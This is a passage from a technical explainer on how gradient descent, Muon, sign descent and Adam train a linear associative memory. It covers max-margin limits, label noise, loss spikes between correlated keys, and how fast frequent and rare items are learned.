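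These networks are not linear, so the theorem does not cover them, but the outcome is what it would predict. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained the effect, also based on the implicit bias of gradient descent. In the single-matrix model, a ratio of 256 would leave a permanent gap of log 256 = 5.5 between two margins. This gap does not change any answer when both margins are positive.

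L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, restored part of the effect of the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The single matrix offers an explanation. A penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² stops the growth where the pull of the data equals the pull towards zero, which happens when

```
λ m (exp m + N − 1) = N p(x)
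```

With three answers and λ = 0.001, the margin stops growing at 5.7 for a key of frequency 0.6 and at 4.2 for a key of frequency 0.1. The penalty leaves the final margins dependent on frequency. Dropout does not penalise large weights, so it does not limit the margins in this way.

### Why training rarely gets there

The fixed part of W shrinks relative to the growing part only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance between W's direction and the max-margin direction falls at this rate, while the loss falls as 1/t, and that both rates are essentially tight. In the three-key example, key 3's margin is 85 per cent of key 1's after 10,000 steps. It reaches 90 per cent after about 3.4 million steps and 95 per cent after about 200 trillion.

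Convergence to the frequency-free limit is much slower with real vocabularies. If frequencies fall as 1/i over 50,000 tokens, the margins of the most and least common tokens end up log 50,000 = 10.8 apart. The rarest token's margin would reach 90 per cent of the largest only when the largest was 108, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps at any ordinary learning rate. If training stops earlier, the common associations are saturated, while the rarest may still be in the phase of steady growth. The frequency-free limit therefore mainly shows the direction in which a matrix trained on text drifts.

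Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last weight layer only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on unseen images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but most of that drop came before the training error reached zero, and from pass 2,000 to 4,000 the error fell only from 8.92 to 8.9 per cent. The experiment supports the claim that the weights grow slowly, but it is weaker evidence that very long training is useful, since the researchers did not measure the network's margins directly.

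The loss on the unseen images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the same period, even as the error fell. Larger weights make every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones, so a rising validation loss does not necessarily mean that the classifier is getting worse.

### Noisy labels give margins a finite target

Endless growth requires that every key always has the same answer. Li and colleagues analyse what happens when it does not. In their model the recorded answer is the true one, except that with probability ν it is a random draw from all N answers. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the actual ones, which happens at the margin

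```
m* = log(1 + N (1 − ν)/ν)
```

With three answers and ν = 0.1, this margin is log 28 = 3.33, and the loss cannot fall below 0.29. The formula does not contain the frequency p(x), so every key ends at the same margin, and frequency only affects how long that takes. With clean data, a permanent gap of log(p_1/p_2) remains between the margins of two keys with frequencies p_1 and p_2.

Noise also makes large steps overshoot, as they did for the key with three answers. With η = 10, the first step now takes the three margins to 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. The first margin is then far above its target of 3.33, and the second step lowers it to 4.9 and raises the others to 2.9 and 1.5. If ηp(x) exceeded about 21 in this example, the margin for x would keep overshooting the target in both directions and could not settle there.

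The matrix stays finite only if noise spreads over all answers. In text, a word usually has some plausible successors and many impossible ones. Suppose a key has one answer in 90 per cent of cases and another in the other 10 per cent. The margin between these two settles at log 9, or about 2.2, but gradient descent keeps pushing down the scores of the answers that never occur, so the matrix grows without limit.

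### The optimizer chooses the norm

The matrix with the largest margin for a given norm depends on which norm is used, and each optimizer favours its own. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives a toy problem with one training example whose margin is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂. Under the Frobenius norm, the best matrix has W₁₁ twice as large as W₂₂, because W₁₁ counts double in the margin. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, this is the larger entry, so the smaller one can grow to the same size without increasing the norm, and the best matrix has W₁₁ = W₂₂.

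Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved which norm belongs to which method for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy on separable data:

| Method | Norm that defines the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Frobenius norm |
| Spectral descent (Muon without momentum, with exact orthogonalization) | Largest singular value |
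| Sign descent, and Adam without its stabilizing constant | Largest absolute entry |

The result for gradient descent is older and comes from Soudry and colleagues. The other methods rescale the gradient, so their steps don't shrink as the residuals do. Fan and colleagues show that sign descent and spectral descent, with a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, approach their maximum margins at a rate of about log t/√t, which is much faster than gradient descent's 1/log t.

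For orthonormal keys that each have their own answer, the Frobenius and spectral norms lead to the same margins. The limit matrix Σ_x (u_f(x) − ū) e_xᵀ stretches all relevant directions equally, so it is optimal under both. The two norms can lead to different margins when several keys share an answer. The norm associated with sign descent and Adam depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the embeddings can change which matrix is best.

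Wu and colleagues question whether Muon, as used in practice, still converges to the spectral max-margin solution. Exact orthogonalization, which sets every non-zero singular value of the update to 1, takes a lot of computation. The standard implementation instead divides the gradient by its norm plus a small constant ε = 10⁻⁷, then applies five rounds of a polynomial approximation. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitably small learning rate, this version converges to the Frobenius max-margin solution, as gradient descent does. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, dividing by its norm plus ε is nearly the same as dividing by a constant. The polynomial is almost linear for tiny inputs, so the update becomes an ordinary gradient step with a larger learning rate. Setting ε to zero while keeping the number of rounds fixed does not restore the spectral solution, and in the toy problem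 it gives a direction that is optimal under neither the spectral nor the Frobenius norm.

This switch comes very late. On separable data the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, so a gradient well below 10⁻⁷ implies a training loss far lower than language models reach on ordinary text. Fan and colleagues saw the same sequence with Adam. The weights first moved towards the solution for the largest absolute entry, and turned towards the Frobenius solution only after Adam's stabilizing constant began to dominate. Both analyses cover linear classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step. A memory factored into two matrices has a different limit.

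## Two correlated keys and a large learning rate

Training tends to give related words similar vectors, so real keys overlap. When two keys have a positive inner product ρ, each gradient write for one also changes the scores of the other, so their margins no longer evolve separately. Cabannes and colleagues study the smallest such case, with two keys and two answers. They find that a large learning rate can make the loss jump upwards several times before it settles, but usually still does better than a small one in the end.

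### Scores as interacting particles

The predictions of the memory depend on W only through the scores s(x, y) = u_yᵀ W e_x. Multiplying the gradient step by u_yᵀ on the left and e_x on the right gives an update for the scores alone:

```
s_new(x, y) = s(x, y)
   + η Σ_x' p(x') (e_x'ᵀ e_x) Σ_z (1[z = f(x')] − p_W(z | x')) (u_zᵀ u_y)
```

The probabilities on the right depend only on the scores, so we can compute how the scores change without tracking W. Cabannes and colleagues treat each score as a particle, and its update as the force that the others exert on it. The force from key x' on key x is proportional to the frequency of x', the residual of x' and the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are orthogonal, only the term x' = x remains. Overlap between answer vectors also couples the scores, but the paper argues that it causes only limited competition as long as the keys are orthogonal.

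### The coupled margins

Let key 1 have answer 1 and key 2 answer 2. The keys have length 1 and overlap ρ, and the two answer vectors are orthonormal. With r_i = 1/(1 + exp m_i) as the residual of key i, one gradient step adds this to W:

```
η p1 r1 (u_1 − u_2) e_1ᵀ  +  η p2 r2 (u_2 − u_1) e_2ᵀ
```

To get the change in m_1, multiply by (u_1 − u_2)ᵀ on the left and e_1 on the right. The write for key 1 contributes 2η p1 r1. The write for key 2 contributes −2η ρ p2 r2, because it pushes towards the opposite answer and reaches key 1 through the overlap. The same calculation for m_2 completes the pair:

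```
m1_new = m1 + 2η (p1 r1 − ρ p2 r2)
m2_new = m2 + 2η (p2 r2 − ρ p1 r1)
```

With ρ = 0 these reduce to the separate margin equations for orthogonal keys. With negative ρ both terms in each bracket are positive, so each write also raises the other key's margin, and a single step from zero makes both answers right. With positive ρ every write for one key lowers the other's margin.

After one step from W = 0, the margins are η(p1 − ρp2) and η(p2 − ρp1). If key 1 is the common one, the rare key starts by moving to the wrong answer whenever ρp1 > p2. This can happen even when the keys are nearly orthogonal. Random vectors in 1,024 dimensions typically have |ρ| ≈ 0.03, and if ρ is positive, that is enough when one key is more than 33 times as frequent as the other, which is common for words.

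### The same memory at two learning rates

Cabannes and colleagues illustrate the model with ρ = 0.95 and p1 = 0.75, at learning rates of 10 and 1. Iterating the two equations from zero gives:

| Step | Margins, η = 10 | Loss, η = 10 | Margins, η = 1 | Loss, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.13, −4.63 | 1.16 | 0.51, −0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.51, 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.78, −0.69 | 0.56 |
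| 3 | 4.05, −2.91 | 0.75 | 0.94, −0.80 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.20, 1.59 | 0.64 | 1.03, −0.86 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 7.24, −5.39 | 1.35 | 1.09, −0.88 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.48, −2.38 | 0.62 | 1.22, −0.83 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 1.72, 2.33 | 0.15 | 1.27, −0.71 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 2.95, 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.32, −0.60 | 0.44 |

At η = 10, the first step writes the common association so strongly that the rare key returns the common key's answer with 99 per cent confidence. The common key's residual is then close to zero and the rare key's is close to one, so the second step almost entirely writes the rare association. This raises m_2 and lowers m_1 by nearly as much. After step 2 both answers are right, but only narrowly, so both residuals are large. The common key dominates the third step because it is more frequent, and the rare key returns the wrong answer again.

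The loss peaks at 1.35 at step 5, after an update that left recall wrong even for the common key, so the swings do not shrink from the start. The memory reaches perfect recall at steps 2, 7, 9, 11 and 13 but loses it on the next step each time. From step 15 on, it keeps perfect recall.

Cabannes and colleagues prove a lower bound on the first spike. They count only the loss of the rare key, p2 log(1 + exp(−m_2)), which is at least −p2 m_2, and so obtain

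```
L(W_1) ≥ η (ρ p1 − p2) p2 = 10 × (0.7125 − 0.25) × 0.25 = 1.156
```

The actual loss is 1.163, so the bound is almost exact here. The bound grows in proportion to η, so the first spike can be arbitrarily high. With these frequencies and this overlap, the loss rises on the first step when η exceeds about 5.5.

At η = 1 the loss falls at every step, but the rare key stays wrong until about step 52, more than three times as long as in the unstable run. The delay isn't visible in the loss curve because the common key, which has three-quarters of the weight, keeps improving.

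### A fast direction and a slow one

Half the sum and half the difference of the two margins show why one learning rate cannot suit this problem. Write A = (m_1 + m_2)/2 for the average margin and D = (m_1 − m_2)/2 for half the gap. Then

```
A_new = A + η (1 − ρ) (p1 r1 + p2 r2)
D_new = D + η (1 + ρ) (p1 r1 − p2 r2)
```

The average margin A depends on how the matrix acts on the difference between the keys, e_1 − e_2. At ρ = 0.95 this vector is short, so learning along it is slow. The gap D depends on how the matrix acts on the sum, e_1 + e_2, a direction the keys share but for which they need opposite outputs. Sensitivity scales with 1 − ρ = 0.05 along the difference and 1 + ρ = 1.95 along the sum, so it is 39 times as great along the sum. Both answers are right exactly when D lies between −A and A.

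At η = 1, D reaches about 1.0 within five steps, where the two writes nearly cancel. A then grows by less than 0.02 per step, and the rare key becomes correct only when A overtakes D at about 0.81. At η = 10, the slow direction moves ten times as far for the same residuals, but D overshoots its balance point on nearly every step.

The overshooting also raises A. A never falls, because its update has no negative term, and whenever D changes, A rises by at least 1/39 as much. A jump from one side of the correct region to the other changes D by at least 2A, so it raises A by at least 5 per cent. In this example the average margin reaches 2.28 after 20 steps at η = 10 and after about 265 steps at η = 1, a larger gap than the tenfold difference in step size would explain.

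Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, make this argument rigorous for all two-dimensional datasets. The region of low loss widens with distance from the origin, so gradient descent can avoid it only by jumping over it, and each jump multiplies the progress in the max-margin direction. This limits the number of jumps, and for sufficiently large η the limit does not depend on η.

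### Why the swings die out

Saturation ends the swings. Once A is large, a moderate imbalance in D produces only a small corrective write, so the step no longer overshoots.

Cabannes and colleagues prove that the average margin then grows logarithmically for any learning rate, while D stays bounded, so both answers are eventually right and W turns towards the max-margin solution. Late in training

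```
A ≈ log(2 η (1 − ρ) √(p1 p2) t)
m_1 − m_2 ≈ log(p1/p2)
```

The gap between the margins is log 3 ≈ 1.1 here, the same as for orthogonal keys with these frequencies. Correlation lowers both margins by log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is 3.0 at ρ = 0.95, so two keys this similar need 20 times as many steps to reach a given margin. Once the swings are over, a larger learning rate simply speeds up training, because η multiplies t in the late formula.

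The paper's bound on D for gradient descent needs a correction. It limits the overshoot by a term proportional to 1 − ρ, but the paper's update rule for D contains 1 + ρ. In the example, the first step takes D to 4.9, above the bound of about 2.8 in the paper's proof. With 1 + ρ in place of 1 − ρ, D is still bounded, but its swings are largest, rather than smallest, for the most similar keys.

### Sharpness and the threshold 2/η

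Whether gradient descent overshoots depends on the learning rate η and the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, measures how fast the slope changes along the most curved direction. In one dimension, with loss Hx²/2, a gradient step turns x into (1 − ηH)x. If ηH is below 2, x moves closer to the minimum at each step, and if ηH is above 2, x changes sign and moves farther away. Gradient descent is therefore locally stable when the sharpness is below 2/η.

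For the two keys, the sharpness is highest at W = 0, where it is 0.49. The descent lemma, a standard result in optimization, guarantees that the loss falls at every step if η is less than 2 divided by this maximum, which gives 4.1. The run at η = 1 satisfies this condition. At η = 10, the sharpness threshold, 2/η, is 0.2, so training starts well above it. Along the path on which the two writes balance, the sharpness drops below 0.2 when the average margin passes about 1.77. The run reaches that margin between steps 12 and 13, and the swings shrink steadily after that.

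A key's residual is never larger than its loss, so the sharpness in this model is at most 2L(W). *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) uses this property of the logistic loss to design a schedule of step sizes, set in advance, that speeds up convergence without oscillation. With a constant learning rate, the loss must fall below 1/η before the bound guarantees a sharpness below 2/η. At η = 10 the loss drops below 0.1 at step 18, although it stops rising after step 14.

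The sharpness falls towards zero only because the margins can grow forever. When no matrix recalls everything, or when labels are noisy, the loss has a minimum at a finite W with some sharpness H*. Gradient descent can settle there if H* is below 2/η, and otherwise it oscillates around the minimum. The paper correctly states that training oscillates when η exceeds 2/H*, but the same sentence states that a small enough learning rate leads to a minimum with sharpness "greater than 2/η". These are the same condition, so "greater" should be "smaller".

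Other work is consistent with the corrected version. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) uses 2/λ* as the upper limit for a locally stable step size, where λ* is the sharpness at the minimum. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes training runs that oscillate and end with a sharpness slightly below 2/η. The same rule gives the limit of about 21 on ηp(x) in the noisy example with three answers.

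If the learning rate is below the threshold at the minimum, gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only when it starts near the minimum. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that, on data no matrix can classify perfectly, gradient descent with a large step can fall into a repeating cycle and never reach the minimum.

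### How large a step pays off

Cabannes and colleagues show how the number of steps the two-key memory needs for perfect recall depends on η, ρ and the frequency ratio. Higher correlation and greater imbalance both lengthen training. Larger learning rates shorten it in most of the settings they cover, but very large ones lengthen it again when the frequencies are similar.

This return occurs, for example, when ρ = 0.75 and the keys have frequencies 0.6 and 0.4. Both answers are right after three steps at η = 1 and after two at η = 3. At η = 10, the second step overshoots so far that the answer for the common key becomes wrong, and recall takes four steps.

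Optimization theorists have studied the same trade-off in logistic regression, the standard linear method for separating two classes. The two-key memory is a logistic regression problem in which each association is one example, and a more frequent association is an example repeated more often. With examples scaled to length 1, the learning rate in that literature is twice the η used here.

Classical theory covers only step sizes small enough that the loss falls at every step. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that gradient descent with any constant step size η converges to the max-margin direction on separable data that meet an extra condition. The constants in their result grow exponentially with η, so it did not show that large steps help.

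*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a large learning rate η the loss may oscillate at first, but this phase ends within a number of steps proportional to η. Afterwards the loss at step t is roughly proportional to 1/(ηt). With T steps available and η proportional to T, the final loss is about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. The paper also constructed a dataset of two conflicting examples on which any run whose loss never rises ends with a loss of at least a constant divided by T, so reaching the faster rate on this dataset requires the loss to rise at some point.

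Their limit on the length of the unstable phase is very loose for the two keys. It allows 48,000 steps at η = 10, while the loss actually stops rising after 14. Four papers from 2026 tightened it:

- Crawshaw and Liu removed the dependence on η for data in two dimensions. Their theorem requires a much larger η than 10 for keys this similar, so it does not formally cover the example. In a test on 256 images of handwritten digits, the transition did not come later as they raised the learning rate.
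- Gong and Li extended the result to any number of dimensions, with a limit that grows only as a power of log η. If the examples span at most two dimensions, as two keys always do, the limit does not depend on η. They also show that the loss never rises when no two examples conflict, which for the two keys means ρ ≤ 0.
- Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, proved that some growth with log η is unavoidable in the worst case once there are at least three examples in three dimensions. An example that contributes almost nothing to the current update can become important again later and restart the swings.
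- Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, covered softmax with any number of answers, which is the setting of the full associative memory. As η grows, gradient descent behaves like the perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s that corrects only the examples it currently gets wrong. For a fixed dataset it reaches any target loss in a fixed number of steps, provided η is large enough.

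The two keys illustrate this last result. At η = 1,000, the first step gives margins of 512.5 and −462.5 and a loss of 116. The second step brings both margins to 37.5 and the loss below 10⁻¹⁶. This speed depends on a lucky frequency ratio. At ρ = 0.95, two huge steps suffice only if the common key is between 2.85 and 3.16 times as frequent as the rare one. With frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, training takes five steps. Musat and Boumal's general limit for the original example is 321.

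These theorems don't rule out a very long unstable phase in a real memory with thousands of correlated keys, because the exponent in Wen and colleagues' worst case grows with the smaller of the number of examples and the number of dimensions. But the worst-case datasets are carefully constructed, and the experiment with digits suggests that typical data behave better. All of the limits also assume that each step uses the full dataset.

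### Opposing signals in neural networks

Something like the contest between two keys also occurs in deep networks. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss of every training image. The images whose loss changed most at each step fell into pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but needed opposite responses to it, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

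One step strengthened the link from sky to plane, which lowered the loss on planes and raised it on everything else in the sky, and the next step did the reverse. These swings grew while the overall loss barely moved, because the two groups were a small part of the data. Eventually the overall loss spiked. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw the same pattern in other image models and in a transformer trained on text. In the transformer, one pair of groups was sequences where "the" follows a colon and sequences where a new line does.

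In the two-key model, the sky corresponds to the shared direction e_1 + e_2, and whatever distinguishes a plane from a bird corresponds to the short vector e_1 − e_2. The shared direction is easy to use but correct for only one group at a time, so gradient descent oscillates along it while slowly learning the difference. Cabannes and colleagues draw this parallel and also observed spikes and oscillating margins in a small transformer.

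Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye and do not formally define an opposing signal. They present opposing signals as a likely cause of instability, supported by experiments and a proof for a simplified network. The proof covers the rise in sharpness but not the oscillation after it.

The two-key model also differs from deep networks in when the spikes occur. Its sharpness is highest at the start and falls as the margins grow, so its spikes come early and fade. In deep networks the sharpness often rises during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that it climbs to about 2/η and then stays near that value, while the loss oscillates but falls in the long run. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new value of 2/η.

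A single matrix with fixed embeddings cannot produce this rise. Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute it to depth, because as later layers amplify useful signals, a small change in how an early layer handles a shared feature has a larger effect on the output. In the small text transformer they tested, much of the curvature was in the embedding layer, which the two-key model keeps fixed. The two-key model can therefore explain how overlap and imbalance turn a large step into a spike, but not why spikes return after thousands of steps without them.

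Random batches also change the pattern. If a batch contains only one of the two keys, its write lowers the other key's margin with nothing to offset it. Rosenfeld and Risteski still found opposite swings in paired groups when they trained with batches of 128 images, but the groups did not alternate at every step.

The optimizers used for large models differ further from plain gradient descent. Momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one, reduced the jumps somewhat in Rosenfeld and Risteski's tests. Adam swung smoothly on one side of the valley instead of bouncing across it, because its effective step along the sharpest direction shrank near the valley floor. Rosenfeld and Risteski built a variant of gradient descent that uses a fixed step wherever a weight's gradient exceeds a threshold and gives less weight to the newest gradient. It matched Adam on two image classifiers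 and in the early training of GPT-2. This supports their account of why Adam helps, though it does not show that opposing signals are the only reason. They also conjecture that batch normalization, which rescales activity inside the network, stabilizes training by weakening these signals.

Adam can also cause spikes. It rescales each weight's step, so its steps do not shrink with the residuals, and that shrinking is what ends the swings between the two keys. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) explains that Adam's stability threshold applies to the curvature after this rescaling, and it traces spikes to a mismatch between the two settings that control how quickly Adam discounts old gradients and old gradient sizes. It also lists rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic as a cause unrelated to the learning rate. According to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), one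 team training large models reduced spikes by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping the batch on which the loss had jumped. This suggests that particular data can set off a spike, which fits the two-key model, but it does not show whether correlated keys were responsible.

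## Many associations with unequal frequencies and room for all

The swings between two overlapping keys disappear when every key has its own direction. The associations then differ mainly in how often they occur. The time gradient descent takes to learn an association is inversely proportional to its frequency, as the margin equation showed, but some other update rules learn all associations at nearly the same speed.

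### A frequent item and a rare one

Suppose N orthonormal keys each have their own answer, and the answers are orthonormal too. Item j then follows the earlier margin equation, exp m − 1 + (N − 1) m = N p_j ηt. Late in training exp m dominates the left side, which gives the loss:

```
exp m_j ≈ N p_j η t
loss_j  = log(1 + (N − 1) exp(−m_j)) ≈ 1/(p_j η t)
L       = Σ_j p_j loss_j ≈ Σ_j 1/(η t) = N/(η t)
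```

The frequency cancels in the average, so every item ends up contributing 1/(ηt), as in the earlier example with three keys. Li and colleagues prove both rates for gradient descent with η = 1.

The approximation holds for an item only once p_j ηt is well above log N, and for rare items this takes a long time. Take N = 1,000, a head item that makes up 1 per cent of the data, and a tail item that is 1,000 times rarer. Solving the margin equation with η = 1 gives:

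| Steps | Loss, head item | Loss, tail item | Tail's contribution to L ÷ head's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 6.90 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 6.81 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 5.91 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00010 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.011 | 1.1 |

Both items start at a loss of log 1,000 = 6.91. After 10,000 steps, the head item is almost perfectly learned and the tail item's loss has barely changed. The two items contribute equally to the average loss only after about ten million steps. For a long stretch before that, the tail item adds several times as much to the average loss as the head item, even though it occurs a thousand times less often.

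These slow rates matter only when something limits η, because a single large enough step can store every association if the keys are orthogonal and the answers are clean. Label noise does limit η. If a fraction ν of the answers is random and N is large, gradient descent can settle only when ηp(x) is below 2/(ν(1 − ν)) for every key, or about 22 at ν = 0.1. The most frequent key therefore limits η, and the tail item is learned at a thousandth of the head item's speed.

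*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a sum of quadratic losses p_j w_j²/2, where p_j is the frequency of item j and w_j is its error. Each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w_j by 1 − ηp_j. With η = 1/p_1, the most frequent item reaches its minimum in one step, but an item 1,000 times rarer keeps 99.9 per cent of its error at each step and needs about 700 steps to halve it.

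### Why Muon writes all items at one rate

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of outer products of orthonormal vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative singular value. At W = 0, the step direction of gradient descent is

```
−∇L = Σ_j p_j (u_j − ū) e_jᵀ
```

where u_j is the answer vector for key j and ū is the mean of all answer vectors. Without ū, this would already be a singular value decomposition, with the frequencies p_j as the singular values. Gradient descent uses them as they are. Muon without momentum sets all the non-zero ones to 1 and so removes the frequencies.

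The vector ū complicates this only slightly when there are many items. Suppose 100 head items each have a frequency of about 0.01 and 100 tail items are 1,000 times rarer. Take any combination of head keys whose coefficients add up to zero. The ū terms cancel, so the matrix stretches this combination by exactly 0.01. There are 99 independent combinations of this kind among the head keys and 99 among the tail keys, which leaves two directions:

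| Direction in key space | Number | Singular value of the gradient | After Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences among head keys | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Differences among tail keys | 99 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Average head key (nearly) | 1 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Average tail key (nearly) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After one Muon step with η = 1, the smallest margin is 1.00 for a head item and 0.99 for a tail item. The tail margin is 1 per cent lower because the update leaves out the average of the tail items. A gradient step with the same η gives margins of 0.01 for a head item and 0.00001 for a tail item.

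Li and colleagues prove that this structure survives throughout training on clean data. They assume M groups of C items each, where all items in a group are equally frequent and C is much larger than M. In the basis of answers and keys, each entry of the update is then within about M/C of the same entry of Σ_j u_j e_jᵀ. Every margin therefore grows by about η per step, and every item's loss falls as N exp(−ηt). In the example with 1,000 items, both the head and the tail item would reach a loss of 0.001 after about 14 steps at η = 1. Gradient descent needs about 100,000 steps for the head item and 100 million for the tail item.

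These step counts exaggerate Muon's advantage, because the same η produces a far larger update under Muon. They also combine two effects. Muon's steps don't shrink as the residuals shrink, which turns the 1/t rate into an exponential one, and the equal singular values of its updates let it learn rare items as fast as common ones. Normalized gradient descent, which divides the whole gradient by its norm, also keeps its steps from shrinking but doesn't equalize the speeds. In simulations by Li and colleagues, it was faster than gradient descent, but slower and less balanced than Muon.

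The balance also depends on having many items of similar frequency. In the France and Japan memory, which has only two associations, the first gradient is a single outer product, so Muon has only one singular value to change. If France is 1,000 times as common as Japan, the first step with η = 1 gives margins of 1.41 for France and 0.0014 for Japan, in proportion to their frequencies. After five steps the margins are 7.1 and 0.26. The model starts to learn the rare association properly only when the common one is saturated. A real vocabulary has many words of nearly equal frequency, so it is closer to the theorem's assumption than to this example.

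Orthogonal keys are a stronger restriction because they require N ≤ d. However, *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani et al., 2026) finds that Muon's first step also recalls far more items than a gradient step when keys are random and overlap.

### Sign descent depends on the coordinate axes

Sign descent changes every weight by η, whatever the size of its gradient. If the embeddings are the coordinate vectors, each entry of W is the score of one answer for one key. For each key, the update raises the correct answer's entry by η and lowers the others by η, so every margin grows by 2η per step regardless of frequency. Kunstner and colleagues proved that in this setting an item's loss falls exponentially at a rate independent of p_j. Li and colleagues showed that sign descent in this basis matches Muon at twice the learning rate.

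The result changes when the embeddings point in other directions. Use the earlier vectors for France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo, and let the two keys be equally common. The first step then has these signs:

```
(u_Paris − u_Tokyo) (e_France − e_Japan)ᵀ = [  1.96   0.28 ]     signs: [ +  + ]

[ −0.28  −0.04 ]            [ −  − ]
```

With η = 1, the margins are 2.24 for France and 0.32 for Japan, although the keys are orthogonal and equally frequent. If Japan becomes more than a third more common than France, the signs in the second column flip. Japan's margin is then 2.24 and France's is −0.32, so the memory returns "Tokyo" for France. With coordinate vectors as embeddings, both margins would be 2 in either case, so the choice of axes matters more here than the frequencies do.

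Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove a general version for one step from zero with two frequency classes. They set the learning rate so that the matrix gives its best-predicted item a probability of 1 − ε, and examine how well it predicts its worst item at that rate.

Under gradient descent, the best item needs a margin of about log(N/ε), and an item with r times its frequency gets r times that margin, so its probability is about (N/ε)^r/N. In the paper's test problem, a fifth of the items make up four-fifths of the data, which gives r = 1/16. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the rare items would have a probability of about 0.002, only twice that of random guessing. Under Muon, the worst item's error is almost the same as the best item's. Under sign descent, learning is perfectly balanced for some embeddings, but for others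 the worst item's probability falls towards zero as N grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the frequencies.

There is no particular reason to expect a trained network's embeddings to line up with the axes. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with 100 items in ten frequency groups and 10 per cent label noise, sign descent in the aligned basis closely tracked Muon. Ordinary sign descent failed to learn the rare items, and its loss oscillated strongly. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, also oscillated and learned the groups unevenly. Muon learned them evenly even though the simulation had as many groups as items per group, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

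### Power-law frequencies

With label noise, each margin has a finite optimal value. Li and colleagues assume that the total frequency of the i-th group is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, and that the number of groups grows with the number of steps T. They prove that for any learning rate at which gradient descent is stable, the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum) falls no faster than 1/T^(1−1/a), up to logarithmic factors.

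The exponent comes from the groups that gradient descent has not yet learned. The most frequent group limits how large η can be while training stays stable, so after T steps gradient descent has learned roughly the groups with frequency above 1/T, which are the T^(1/a) most frequent. The remaining groups make up a share of about T^(−(1−1/a)) of the data, and their loss is still high.

Muon is limited by its step size instead. Its margins all have to move by about log N, so a run of T steps needs a learning rate η of about log(N)/T. At the target, the margins swing back and forth by about η. The loss is quadratic near its minimum, so the swings add about η² to it, and the excess loss is at most about (log(N)/T)². For a = 1.5, halving the excess loss takes gradient descent at least eight times as many steps, ignoring logarithms, and Muon about 1.4 times as many.

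Li and colleagues also derive a speed-up by a factor of C, the group size, for a problem of fixed size. They use the same learning rate for both methods, although gradient descent remains stable at a rate of order C, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method performs at its best learning rate.

Word frequencies in text have an exponent close to 1, which these theorems exclude. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) also covers exponents at and below 1. Its model predicts the next token from the current one using a single matrix, with coordinate vectors as embeddings and a squared loss instead of cross-entropy. Kunstner and Bach assume that the frequencies of each token's successors follow the same power law as the overall token frequencies.

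When a = 1, the token of rank k is 1/k times as frequent as the most common one. With η = 1/p_1, gradient descent learns the tokens up to a rank of about 2t in t steps and hardly changes the rest. The initial error at rank k is proportional to 1/k, so the learned tokens account for a fraction log(2t)/log N of the total. Gradient descent therefore needs about ½N^(1−ε) steps to reduce the error above the minimum to a fraction ε of its initial value. When ε is small, this number grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size N.

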